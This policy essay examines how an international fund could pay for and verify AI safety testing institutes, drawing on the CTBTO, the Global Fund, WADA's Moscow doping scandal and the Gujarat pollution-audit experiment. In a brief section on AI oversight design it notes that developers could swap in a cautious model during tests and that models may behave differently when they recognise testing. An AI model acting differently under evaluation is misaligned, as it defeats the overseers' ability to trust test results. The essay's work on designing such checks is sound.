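If the developer keeps the tested version available, an evaluation of an AI model is easier to repeat than a nursing home inspection, because a home's residents and staff change between visits. There are also few enough advanced models that a fund could repeat part of every evaluation, whereas CMS repeats about one in a hundred inspections.

With so few models, a fund would learn more by comparing answers to individual test questions, of which there may be thousands, than by counting how many dangerous models each institute missed. The fund should randomly choose which tests to repeat, as researchers did with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, and give the institute no say in the choice. It should also record who worked on each test, because AI testing is a small field and the same firm could easily be hired for both the original test and the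 repeat.

A missed problem also matters more in a widely used model than in a single home. A miss rate of 14% would be hard to accept for tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

A weak institute should also be easier to replace. An institute in Singapore can take over most of the tests of one in London without moving staff, unless the tests depend on local knowledge or secure access. But it needs staff with time to run them. If a fund supports n institutes of equal size and one drops out, each of the others has to do 1/(n − 1) more work, which is 50% more with three institutes and 20% more with six. If six institutes each cost $5 million a year and capacity costs the same everywhere, keeping 20% spare capacity at each would cost the fund about $6 million a year. That is a lot to pay for staff who are not always busy, though they could use the time to repeat tests.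 The fund's agreements with developers would also have to let it move a test to another institute without negotiating access again.

If the fund has such a reserve, it can credibly threaten to move the work. It could still start by holding back part of a grant until late tests arrive, a milder method like the one that worked in the state with 113 overdue inspections. The amount withheld should be small enough that the institute can keep its testers while it catches up.

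Late inspections are a bigger problem for AI than for nursing homes. An inspector who visits a nursing home three months late can still find most of what was wrong and make the home fix it. If an AI audit is three months late, the developer may have already released the model, and if people can download the model, nobody can take it back.

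## How do treaty bodies pay for monitoring stations and laboratories that states run?

The organisation that watches for secret nuclear explosions pays for most of the instruments, lets its member states run them, and collects the raw measurements itself. Federal officials who doubt a state's inspection of a nursing home can send a second team, but nobody can repeat a secret explosion to find out whether a seismometer recorded it properly, so the organisation doesn't wait for its members to report what their instruments measured.

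The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It isn't in force yet because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. A preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO after the organisation it is meant to become, has built most of the monitoring system and operates it provisionally.

### Stations in 89 countries

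The CTBTO's monitoring system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. Some stations measure tremors in the ground, and others detect sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, or radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025, 293 stations were certified, eight more were equipped but not certified, and work on 13 had not started, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

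Under Article IV of the treaty, which CTBTO (2023) reprints, the states that host the stations own and operate them, but the central secretariat has authority over the whole system. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* requires a host to let the secretariat's staff into a station to check the equipment and communication links, and to change equipment or procedures that don't meet the agreed requirements.

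CTBTO also tries to sign a facility agreement with each host government. The government promises to run the station, supply electricity and send the data to Vienna, and it exempts CTBTO's equipment from taxes and customs duties. CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* counts 42 agreements in force, with countries that host about 55% of the facilities. The United States and China have none, but CTBTO still certified a Chinese station in 2025, so an agreement is evidently not a precondition for taking part. It mostly makes repairs easier, which matters because CTBTO sent 350 shipments to host countries in 2025.

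To be certified, a station must meet technical specifications and perform well enough in operation. CTBTO then signs a maintenance contract with the local operator, and it reviews the certificate again after any change that significantly affects the station's data. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports such contracts for 170 stations and noble gas systems (detectors for radioactive gases such as xenon). The operators are in effect contractors who propose a budget. CTBTO's *Technical Training for Station Managers of IMS stations Operating under PCA contracts* lists an exercise in writing such a proposal, along with sessions on formal reports and unplanned repairs.

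The stations and CTBTO's computers exchange about 36 gigabytes of data and analysis a day over satellite, internet and land links. Analysts in Vienna work out where and when each event happened and filter out those that look natural. Every member can get the raw data as well as the analysis, so a government that distrusts the analysts in Vienna can have its own scientists redo the work. The treaty leaves it to the members, not CTBTO, to judge whether a country has tested a bomb.

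All this cost $3.15 billion from 1997 to 2025, including the 2025 budget. About 80% went to verification, and $558 million of the total paid for installing and upgrading stations. The 2025 budget was $139 million, and members agreed on the same amount for 2026. If the verification share has stayed at 80%, CTBTO spends roughly $330,000 a year on verification for each planned facility, although some of that pays for the data centre and training inspectors.

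### Who pays for which station?

The treaty divides the seismic stations into 50 primary stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send data when CTBTO requests it. CTBTO pays to build, run, maintain and guard the primary stations and the ocean, air and radioactivity stations. It pays the laboratories a fee for each service.

For an auxiliary station, the CTBTO pays to bring the equipment up to standard, send the data and verify that nobody has altered them. It also pays to build a new station where no suitable one exists. The host state pays for everyday operation and repairs.

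A decent argument for this split is that many countries already ran seismic stations to study earthquakes, so if the CTBTO had taken over the running costs, its money would have replaced national funding and bought little extra data. But this assumes that the host can and will keep the station running.

A host may also pay for construction or upgrades itself and deduct the cost from its assessed contribution. It can deduct at most half of what it owes in any year, but it can spread the deduction over several years. For example, a country that owes $400,000 a year and spends $1 million on a new station can deduct at most $200,000 a year, so it needs five years to recover the cost. A host can share the deduction with another country if CTBTO's executive council approves. CTBTO's *Financial Regulations and Rules* (2022) contains separate rules for announcing a deduction and for establishing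 the claim.

The cap prevents countries with good engineers from paying their dues entirely in equipment, which would leave CTBTO little cash for stations elsewhere. An AI fund could let a country with a strong testing institute pay part of its contribution in test suites on similar terms. The fund and the country would need to agree on a price first, because the country would have an incentive to value its own software highly.

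### Do stations perform worse when the host pays?

CTBTO publishes the share of expected data it receives from each network. The table combines figures from the 2025 background document, CTBTO (2019), CTBTO (2021) and CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2023).

| Year | Primary seismic (CTBTO pays running costs) | Auxiliary seismic (host pays) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
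| 2018 | 87.8% | 85.2% | 2.6 points |
| 2020 | 93.4% | 87.8% | 5.6 points |
| 2022 | 91.7% | 83.5% | 8.2 points |
| 2024 | 87.8% | 84.1% | 3.7 points |

The auxiliary stations did worse in all four years, by five points on average. In 2022 the average auxiliary station was missing about 60 days of data and the average primary station about 30. The gap then narrowed, but mainly because the primary stations got worse.

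These figures alone don't show that the host's payment explains the difference. The ocean stations, which CTBTO pays for, reached only 84.5% in 2024, hardly better than the auxiliary stations. But there are only 11 ocean stations, so one that is silent all year lowers their average by nine points. Equipment is also aging throughout the system. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar, in *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment*, note that many stations have reached the end of their service life or soon will. This may well explain the decline of the primary stations.

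CTBTO's analysis of failures provides better evidence. *The International Monitoring System Infrasound Network* (Campus, 2024) sorts them by how often they happen and how much data is lost. Equipment and infrastructure failures were common at both auxiliary and primary stations, but much more data was lost at the auxiliary ones. The obvious explanation is that primary stations are repaired faster because CTBTO pays for them. Many primary stations also have several sensors and can keep working when one breaks, which may also limit the loss.

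CTBTO staff think money is part of the problem. In *The Auxiliary Seismic Network of the International Monitoring System Challenges and Opportunities*, Bianchi, Pereira and colleagues (2023) explain that the secretariat can help an auxiliary station remotely and train its operators, but can do little if a fix would cost the secretariat money. If the host state can't pay either, the station stops sending data, sometimes for a long time.

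According to the annual report, the difficulty lies specifically in developing countries whose stations don't belong to a larger network with its own maintenance programme. A lone station in a poor country may not have the experts that an auxiliary station working with the US Geological Survey can call on. The published averages combine both kinds of station, so an average of 84% could mean that every station loses two months of data a year, or that about 17 of the 110 certified stations send nothing and the rest send everything. CTBTO could settle much of the question by publishing separate figures for stations with and without such a network.

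Voluntary contributions fill some of the gap. CTBTO's *Training for auxiliary seismic station operators* reports that a 2010 European Union contribution paid for training, and that one Indonesian participant named power cuts as a main cause of lost data at the country's six stations. *International collaboration for sustaining CTBTO International Monitoring System auxiliary seismic stations* (Sundod, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) still lists Indonesia among the countries where donors are paying for upgrades. Two Indonesian stations and one in Kazakhstan resumed operation in 2025. The repairs seem to work, but equipment wears out every year, and donors decide each time whether to help.

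An AI fund that pays only for an institute's computers would similarly be counting on the institute's government to pay the staff. That's reasonable in London, but in a country that has never employed anyone to test AI models, the fund should probably expect to pay salaries for a long time.

### The atomic energy agency asks its members for research

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has its own inspectors and laboratories near Vienna. But it relies on governments to do and pay for much of its research.

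The agency publishes a list of what its inspectors need. More than twenty governments and the European Commission have support programmes and choose which requests to accept. The United States started the first programme in the 1970s. A government that accepts a request pays its own laboratories or companies to do the work, or lends the agency an expert and keeps paying the expert's salary. Canada and Sweden, for instance, developed a camera that detects the faint glow of spent nuclear fuel under water, so that inspectors can check the fuel without lifting it out of the pool.

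This gives the agency access to research that its own budget could never buy. Governments can easily defend the spending at home because the money goes to domestic scientists. But the agency can't make governments do the work it needs. A government may prefer developing a new camera to the dull job of testing old software, and if its laboratory is two years late, the agency has no payment to withhold. A country may also supply instruments that inspectors later use in its own plants, so the agency has outsiders look for weaknesses in new equipment before authorising it.

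An AI fund could also publish such a list, and countries with strong institutes would probably take on some of the work. But the fund would still need its own money for whatever nobody volunteers to do.

The agency also sends dust samples to outside laboratories in member countries, which often analyse them at their governments' expense. Inspectors wipe surfaces in a nuclear plant with small cloths, and the uranium particles the cloths pick up can reveal whether someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. The agency removes the plant's name before it sends out a cloth, sends material from the same place to more than one laboratory, and mixes in control samples whose contents it knows. A laboratory that wanted to protect its own country would therefore have trouble knowing which results to falsify.

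### Chemical tests with known answers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) goes further in testing the laboratories it uses. It has a small laboratory in the Netherlands but sends samples from investigations to designated laboratories that member states run and finance.

Laboratories earn OPCW designation through proficiency tests. One laboratory adds chemicals to water, soil or other material, the participants have about two weeks to identify them, and another laboratory helps evaluate the answers. A participant generally needs at least two A grades and one B in its last three tests to be designated. It fails a test outright if it reports a relevant chemical that isn't there. Designated laboratories have to keep taking the tests, and the OPCW can suspend any whose results deteriorate.

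The severe penalty for a false alarm makes sense, because one mistaken report of nerve agent could start an international crisis. The penalty may also make a laboratory hesitate to report a finding when the evidence is faint. An AI fund would have to weigh false alarms against missed dangers. In a test of what a model can do, a missed danger is often worse, provided that somebody repeats the test before the fund acts on the result.

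In a real investigation, the OPCW has at least two designated laboratories analyse each sample that leaves the site. The inspected country can keep a portion of the sample, which protects it against a false accusation. The CTBTO tests its laboratories much as the OPCW does, with a proficiency exercise every year. In 2025 it also assessed three of them individually.

A proficiency test shows that a laboratory can find nerve agent when it tries, but very little about what it would report if its own government didn't want the agent found.

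### The Moscow laboratory

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets standards for the laboratories that test athletes for banned drugs and accredits those that meet them. It accredited the Moscow laboratory, which was well equipped and directed by Grigory Rodchenkov, a respected chemist.

In 2016 the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren, whom WADA had asked to investigate, described how the laboratory hid positive results. When a first analysis found a drug, the laboratory told the sports ministry. The deputy minister then decided whether to "save" the athlete. If he chose to, the laboratory entered a negative result in WADA's database. McLaren found that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in the cover-up or benefited from it between 2011 and 2015.

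At the Sochi Winter Olympics in 2014, foreign specialists were present, so the laboratory needed another method. Each athlete's urine was in two sealed bottles. At night, staff passed the bottles of protected athletes through a hole in the wall to an adjoining room. Officers of the Russian security service had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps. They replaced the urine with clean urine the athletes had given months earlier, and the staff added salt or water to match the original records.

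WADA's accreditation scheme failed to stop any of this. WADA regularly sent the laboratory samples with known contents, and the scheme allowed for some to be disguised as ordinary athletes' samples. But the ministry had nobody to protect when a sample was a disguised test, so the laboratory had no reason to lie about it. In 2013 WADA also doubted the accuracy of the laboratory's results and threatened to suspend it. The laboratory improved its technical work, which did not address the false reporting, and was allowed to handle the Olympics.

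The second bottle didn't help either. A laboratory normally opens it only after the first has tested positive, to protect the athlete from a false accusation, so after a false negative the second bottle stays sealed. Both bottles were also in the same building, under the control of the same people.

Whistleblowers exposed the scheme. The runner Yuliya Stepanova and her husband, who had worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, went to German television in 2014. When WADA then announced an inspection, Rodchenkov had more than 1,400 samples destroyed. He later fled to the United States and described the system himself.

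WADA suspended the Moscow laboratory in November 2015 and withdrew its accreditation the next year. Laboratories abroad took over the testing of Russian athletes. WADA also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, gained stronger powers to punish national bodies that break the rules, and now requires laboratories to be independent of any organisation that could put undue pressure on them. Outsiders will find this independence hard to check, however, because pressure can be informal, like the deputy minister's telephone calls in the Moscow case, and so not appear on an organisation chart.

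In 2019 Russia handed over the laboratory's database as a condition for returning to international sport. WADA already had an earlier copy from a whistleblower. Its investigators compared the two and found that someone had deleted and altered records before the handover. The Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld sanctions against Russia in 2020 but halved their length to two years. If WADA had received a copy of each measurement when it was made, as CTBTO does, it wouldn't have needed the whistleblower's copy.

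### What would a sealed sensor be for an AI model?

A program could record every question that an institute puts to a model, along with the settings and the answers. It would digitally sign these records and send a copy to the fund during the test, so the fund could tell if the institute later changed an answer. In the joint test of Llama-3.1 405B, the institutes found their technical mistakes because they chose to compare their logs. This arrangement would give a fund the same kind of logs without relying on institutes to volunteer them.

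A complete log still doesn't prove which model gave the answers. The developer could send the institute's questions to a more cautious version than the one it sells, much as an athlete might swap a urine sample. To rule this out, the examiners would need to compute a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights on the developer's computers and compare it with the fingerprint of the version in public use. They would also have to trust the machine that computes the fingerprint.

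A split sample is easier to arrange with an AI model, because a second institute can repeat the test on a stored copy. Given the Moscow case, the fund should choose an institute under a different government and have it recheck some of the reassuring results as well as the alarming ones.

Models with planted flaws could serve as proficiency tests. Suppose an institute conceals a random 30% of the dangers it finds. If the fund slips ten flawed models into the institute's normal work, the chance that it conceals at least one of them is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But an institute might choose what to conceal, as the Moscow laboratory did. If it protects only its country's leading AI company, it would report all ten flaws honestly, unless the fund could disguise a flawed model as one of that company's products. This is much harder than removing a plant's name from a cloth, because there are few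 leading companies and testers can often recognise a model by the way it writes.

Testing AI models also differs from the CTBTO's monitoring in two other ways. An examiner has to think of the right questions, which takes more imagination than operating a seismometer. If the institute asks poor questions, even the most secure log can only show that it did. An AI model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, whereas an explosion is unaffected by being measured.

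The CTBTO can also make all its raw data available to every member, so members can check each other's work. An AI fund couldn't share a log containing a model's instructions for making a virus more contagious that widely. It would have to restrict such logs to a few institutes, and everyone else would have to trust those institutes.

The biggest difference between monitoring nuclear tests and examining AI models is the number of places one can observe from. According to CTBTO's 2021 document, 22 stations helped locate North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and 189 helped locate its sixth, much larger test in 2017. The area where the test could have taken place shrank from 880 to 109 square kilometres. If one host had tampered with its station, the others would still have recorded the explosion, and the false reading would have stood out. Examiners of an unreleased AI model usually lack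 such independent vantage points, because they all depend on access from the same developer, which can restrict it for all of them at once.

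## What can be learned from global funds that have no field staff?

The CTBTO receives measurements directly from its stations, but sensors can't record whether a nurse in Malawi treated a child for malaria. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has to find this out with no employees in the country. According to its *Annual Financial Report 2025*, the fund paid out almost $4 billion in grants that year, and its 1,115 employees all work at its headquarters in Geneva. Local organisations spend the money, and firms that the fund hires check on them.

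### Following one grant

Donors pledge money every three years. The fund divides it using a formula based mainly on how much disease each country has and how rich it is, then sends each country a letter with its share. Suppose the fund offers one country $60 million for malaria.

A national committee, called a Country Coordinating Mechanism, decides what to ask for. Its members come from government, charities, universities, businesses and groups of people living with the diseases, so that the health minister does not decide alone. The committee also nominates a principal recipient, the organisation that receives and accounts for the money. It may be a ministry or a charity, and often passes much of the money on to smaller organisations.

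The application then goes to the Technical Review Panel, a group of outside health experts. They might object to a plan to buy a type of mosquito net that no longer works in the region. Geneva staff who have worked with a country for years may find it harder to reject such a plan. According to the Global Fund's grant-making instructions, an internal committee recommends the grant once the staff and the recipient have agreed on a budget and targets, and the board approves it unless a member objects.

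The local fund agent, often an accounting firm, checks the plans before anyone signs and monitors the spending afterwards. The fund also pays in stages to limit how much it can lose. Each year it reviews the grant's performance and risks and decides how much to release over the next 12 months, according to the Global Fund's *Grant Life Cycle*. An Inspector General audits grants and investigates fraud, and reports to the board so that the executive director doesn't supervise investigations of the organisation's own grants.

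These checks look cheap. In 2025 the fund spent $39.4 million on local agents (about $140,000 per active grant), $10.5 million on the national committees, and $11.8 million on the Inspector General's office. Together these costs equal about 1.6% of the grant money paid out, not counting the cost of the recipients' own paperwork or the Geneva staff who read it.

The fund's total operating costs were $436 million. The fund reports that they rose from 6% of its spending in 2024 to 15% in 2025, but most of that increase comes from accounting rules, which count a grant when the fund commits the money. As a share of the cash it paid out, they rose from about 8% to 10%.

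### Committees that choose among their own members

The Global Fund set six conditions for national committees, including an open choice of principal recipient and rules on conflicts of interest. By October 2015 only 9 of the 101 committees it had assessed fully met the requirements, according to the Global Fund Office of the Inspector General's *The Global Fund Country Coordinating Mechanism* (2016). The 20 countries with the riskiest grants all had committees that fell short, but the fund kept paying. It could hardly enforce the conditions without hurting the people they were meant to help. The US agency that never replaced a failing state's nursing home inspectors faced the same problem.

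Conflicts of interest are as hard to avoid in a small country as they were among the Alignment Project's advisers. The Global Fund Office of the Inspector General (2024) found that in Benin, the president of the principal recipient chaired the committee that chose the recipient, and voted on the choice. Until March 2022, Benin's head of state led both the committee and the national council that fights the three diseases, and a junior member would probably not have asked him to leave the room.

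The fund introduced a code of conduct for committee members in 2021 and spent $15 million on a programme to improve the committees. The Global Fund Office of the Inspector General (2023) rated the programme only partially effective, though the pandemic had delayed much of it. The 93 participating committees could choose where they wanted help. Seventy-eight picked coaching in how to oversee grants, but only 22 picked in-depth training on ethics and conflicts of interest, which a committee with something to hide was unlikely to choose.

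Better oversight may improve grants. The 2016 audit cites a finding that 79% of poorly rated grants improved after their committees received help. But the figure comes from Grant Management Solutions, which was one of the organisations providing such help, and some grants with very poor ratings would have improved anyway.

### The missing $34 million

The local agent proved useful early on. In 2005 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, the fund's agent in Uganda, found serious mismanagement in a health ministry unit that handled the grants. The fund suspended all five of its grants to Uganda in August and resumed them in November. The fund's Inspector General later found that about $4 million had gone missing or lacked proper receipts in Mali, and in December 2010 the fund suspended two malaria grants there and ended a tuberculosis grant.

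Then, in January 2011, the Associated Press reported on fraud in several countries. The fund was trying to recover $34 million, about 0.3% of the $13 billion it had paid out. The Global Fund (2012) pointed out that its own Inspector General had discovered the losses and that they had already been published by the fund. Germany and Sweden still held back contributions. A fund that looks hard for fraud and publishes what it finds can therefore lose more contributions than one that doesn't look.

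The Global Fund's board appointed an independent panel. In its formal decision on the panel's findings, *High-Level Independent Review Panel* (2011), the board admitted "significant weaknesses of fiduciary control and financial oversight". Aidspan's *Excerpts From the High Level Panel's Recommendations* (2011) lists the panel's recommendations, which included a new process for approving grants and a clear policy on how much risk to accept.

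The Global Fund tightened its controls, possibly too much. In the Office of the Inspector General's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Inspector General describes the checks on grants as increasingly "compliance heavy" and thinks staff will stay too cautious until someone tells them which risks they may take.

### What the Inspector General still finds

In 2025 the fund's investigators identified $17.2 million of spending that broke the rules. In Tanzania, a principal recipient misled the fund about how it had chosen a smaller organisation for a contract worth more than $4 million. The winner had scored poorly, and the principal recipient had undeclared ties to it. The fund had to pause some of the work and move some community services to another organisation.

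In Malawi, a vehicle supplier submitted fake invoices during 2020 and 2021 campaigns to spray homes against mosquitoes, and the recipient's finance staff made fraudulent payments. The recipient kept such poor records that investigators couldn't tell how much of its other spending on vehicles was genuine.

The $17.2 million is about 0.4% of what the fund paid out that year, but it doesn't measure how common misuse is. Unlike the EU's auditors, who sample the whole budget, the Inspector General investigates where she expects trouble or where someone has complained. This catches more fraud per investigator but gives no overall error rate. Complaints fell by 22% in 2025, to 416. She thinks this is partly because the fund was less active in the countries, so the drop doesn't show that people became more honest.

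Her office is also slow. In 2025 its investigation reports took an average of 33 months to produce, against a target of 20. Over three years, the fund's managers completed on time only 20% of the actions they had agreed with her office after earlier audits and investigations. When donor cuts disrupted the fund in early 2025, the Inspector General paused her country audits so that staff could focus on keeping services going. This was understandable, but it left fewer people checking while recipients were hurriedly rewriting their budgets.

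If a country doesn't repay misspent money, the Global Fund can subtract up to twice the sum from its next grants. In 2025 it cut the Democratic Republic of Congo's allocation by $7.9 million because regional offices had never accounted for $3.9 million in advances, according to its *Recoveries Report* (2026). Not all such cases involve theft. South Africa lost $2.8 million because of $1.4 million in taxes on grant spending, and Indonesia lost $1.7 million because of $840,000 in such taxes.

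A penalty of twice the sum taken deters a government that weighs gains against losses only if the government expects the fund to catch it at least half the time. The official who took the money may not care about the penalty, since the health programme pays it. The fund cuts funding in this way only when it expects no serious disruption.

### Does the money save lives?

The fund estimates that its partnership has saved 70 million lives since 2002. This figure depends on an estimate of how many people would have died otherwise. It also includes the results of whole national programmes, which governments and other donors help pay for, so it describes what they and the fund achieved together. Still, HIV drugs and mosquito nets have worked well in trials, and paying for them almost certainly saved a great many people.

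The fund relies on much weaker evidence when it judges a particular grant. It reviews performance before releasing the next year's money, but the figures often come from local clinics. In 2025 the Inspector General reported significant and persistent problems with data in Nigeria, and Togo's health facilities still had poor data although the fund had invested in better systems. Malaria was rising in both countries. A local agent can compare a clinic's report with its register, but this won't catch errors in the register itself.

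The fund's recipients also find it harder to spend money on general health systems than on a single disease. By June 2025, they had spent 45% of the budget for health systems, such as laboratories and data systems, compared with 72% of the rest. One reason is that a country usually has a malaria programme that can take the money, but nobody in particular is in charge of strengthening health systems. A grant for AI testing capacity could easily run into the same problem.

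### The ozone fund pays by the kilogram

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Developing countries argued that richer ones had done most of the damage and should pay for the phase-out. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which has a small secretariat in Montreal. The World Bank and three UN agencies prepare and supervise most of its projects for a fee.

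Developing countries hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee, and developed countries hold the other seven. The committee normally decides by consensus. If it has to vote, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither group can spend the money against the other's wishes. For example, if all seven donors and three recipients support a proposal, it has ten votes, enough for two-thirds, but it fails because three isn't a majority of the recipients.

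The Multilateral Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without a harmful chemical. Suppose a refrigerator factory uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year. New equipment costs $600,000, and the replacement chemicals cost another $50,000 over the period the fund covers. The total is $650,000, or $13 for each kilogram of yearly CFC use. In the 1990s the fund's limit for household refrigerators was $13.76 per kilogram, so this project would have qualified. Owners who also wanted a bigger factory had to pay for the expansion themselves.

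Later the fund moved from single factories to agreements with whole countries. In 1999 it promised China $150 million over about ten years to stop producing CFCs. Each payment depended on an audit showing that China had stayed below the agreed limit. Auditors visited the factories and compared their reported output with the raw materials they had used. If a plant had reported making 500 tonnes of CFCs but had used enough carbon tetrachloride to make 1,000, the auditors would have had reason to suspect under-reporting. China closed nearly all its remaining plants in 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline.

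Measuring results in kilograms made this much easier. Scientists had worked out how much ozone each chemical destroys compared with CFC-11, so the fund could add up amounts of different chemicals. A kilogram of halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten kilograms of CFC-11. It also helped that the treaty set limits and deadlines and that companies had already developed substitutes. Developing countries did phase out CFCs, but the fund was only part of the reason, because the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it.

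### When the count goes wrong

Even when an output is easy to count, a fund can get the wrong number if the recipient does the counting. From 2000, the vaccine fund Gavi offered governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of a common vaccine. Governments reported 13.9 million additional children. In 2008, researchers led by Stephen Lim estimated from household surveys that the real number was about 7.4 million. At $20 each, Gavi should have paid roughly $150 million, but it had paid $290 million. The gap is large, though surveys also contain errors and some countries had exaggerated their vaccination rates before the payments began.

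Even when results are counted accurately, paying for them can give people a reason to make the problem worse. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when they make a refrigerant. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that plants in Russia produced more HFC-23 than ever before once they could earn credits for destroying it.

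The ozone fund had a different problem because its auditors could only visit factories they knew about. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although production should have stopped. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace at least 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China, where investigators found foam makers still using the chemical. China cracked down, and emissions fell again. Like nuclear explosions, illegal CFCs leave traces that people in other countries can measure.

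### What could an AI fund borrow?

An AI fund could ask each country to apply through a national committee. The committee would know which languages people use with AI models and which power grids or banks need protection. It would probably have a worse conflict of interest than Benin's, since many countries have only one institute that can test advanced models. The institute's director should advise the committee but have no vote on the grant, and the fund should publish the votes.

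Such committees would also have little reason to ask for tests that benefit everyone. The Global Fund sets aside some money for multi-country projects on problems that cross borders, but most of its grants go to single countries. An AI fund would probably need to spend most of its money on shared projects, since people everywhere use the same few leading models. The proposed UN fund for AI would have to decide early how to divide its money.

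Equal seats for donors and recipients would carry over less well. They protect poorer countries from richer ones, but in AI testing the sharper conflict may be between countries that host the leading developers and those that don't. If a fund required a majority in each group, the host countries could veto tests of their own companies. That rule would be safer for approving the budget than for choosing what to test.

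Local verification is easier to copy. An agent could check that an institute has hired the testers it promised, bought the computers and kept its records. Judging by the Global Fund's fees, this would probably be affordable. A confidential line for complaints would cost little and might reveal what the agent misses. But an accountant can't judge whether a test would find a dangerous ability, so the fund would also need technical reviewers. They would have to be much faster than the Global Fund's investigators, because a developer may replace a model several times in 33 months.

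Of these funds' practices, payment by results would transfer least well to AI safety. Researchers can't say how many cybersecurity flaws are as bad as one tendency to deceive users, so an AI safety fund would have no common scale for adding results together, as the ozone fund does. The Global Fund can also draw on trials that show fairly well what HIV drugs do for a patient, but nobody has measured how much harm a given AI test prevents.

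The fund could pay for each completed test instead, but this would change which tests institutes run. Suppose it pays $20,000 per test, and a routine test takes one person a week, while a search for a new kind of danger takes ten weeks and may find nothing. Routine tests would then earn the institute ten times as much for the same amount of work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described this problem in 1991. If a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, a strong reward for that one draws effort away from the other.

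Paying an institute for each flaw it finds would encourage it to split one flaw into ten reports, and if developers shared the money for fixing flaws, they could profit from leaving some in. Paying for a low number of flaws would be worse, because the institute could earn the money by not looking. In the ozone fund's audits, everyone wanted a result of zero, and auditors could check it against the raw materials, but a fund has no similar way to check a report of zero flaws in an AI model.

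An AI fund can still tie some payments to things it can verify, such as complete test records, a repeat of another institute's test, or the share of planted flaws that an institute finds. These payments would make up a modest part of the grant. The rest would have to cover salaries and computers, including in months when the testers find nothing.

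## Who should pay the auditor when the audited company has the money?

AI companies could easily pay for audits of their own models, but it is hard to use their money without letting them influence the auditors. The best evidence on how to do this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where economists changed how factories' pollution auditors were chosen and paid.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

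In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the factory's waste water and smoke, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had some sensible safeguards: no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

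The prices suggested that the system wasn't working. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimated in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time). Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and some people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price an auditor can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator believed the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry representatives then asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator ignored the reports.

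### A draw, a fixed fee and a second visit

The experiment covered all 473 factories due for this kind of audit in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges audited a different class of factory, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.

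In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for dust in their smoke. In the back-checks, 59% did. Most of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, low enough to look legal but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

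The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. But 39% of dust readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so some auditors were still understating pollution.

In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems. They reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them, which suggests that dishonest auditors alone don't explain the old results.

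Factories in the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary across factories. The size of this effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap.

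Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish severe violations. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10%. An honest report gave a factory a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it. An AI fund can pay for honest audits, but it will often depend on a government to act on the results.

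The new system also did nothing about factories that avoided the audit. About 30% of factories in each group sent no report in a typical year, although the regulator could shut them down for it. Some had closed or claimed that the rule didn't apply to them.

### Which part of the package worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the random draw, the fixed fee and the back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There were too few factories to test each measure separately.

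The researchers had good reasons to expect each change to depend on the others. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought in business even if the regulator back-checked some of the work. If the researchers had paid more but checked nothing, an auditor could have kept the extra money and invented the readings as before. And if they had drawn auditors at random but left the price below the cost of the measurements, even an honest auditor would have lost money by doing the job properly.

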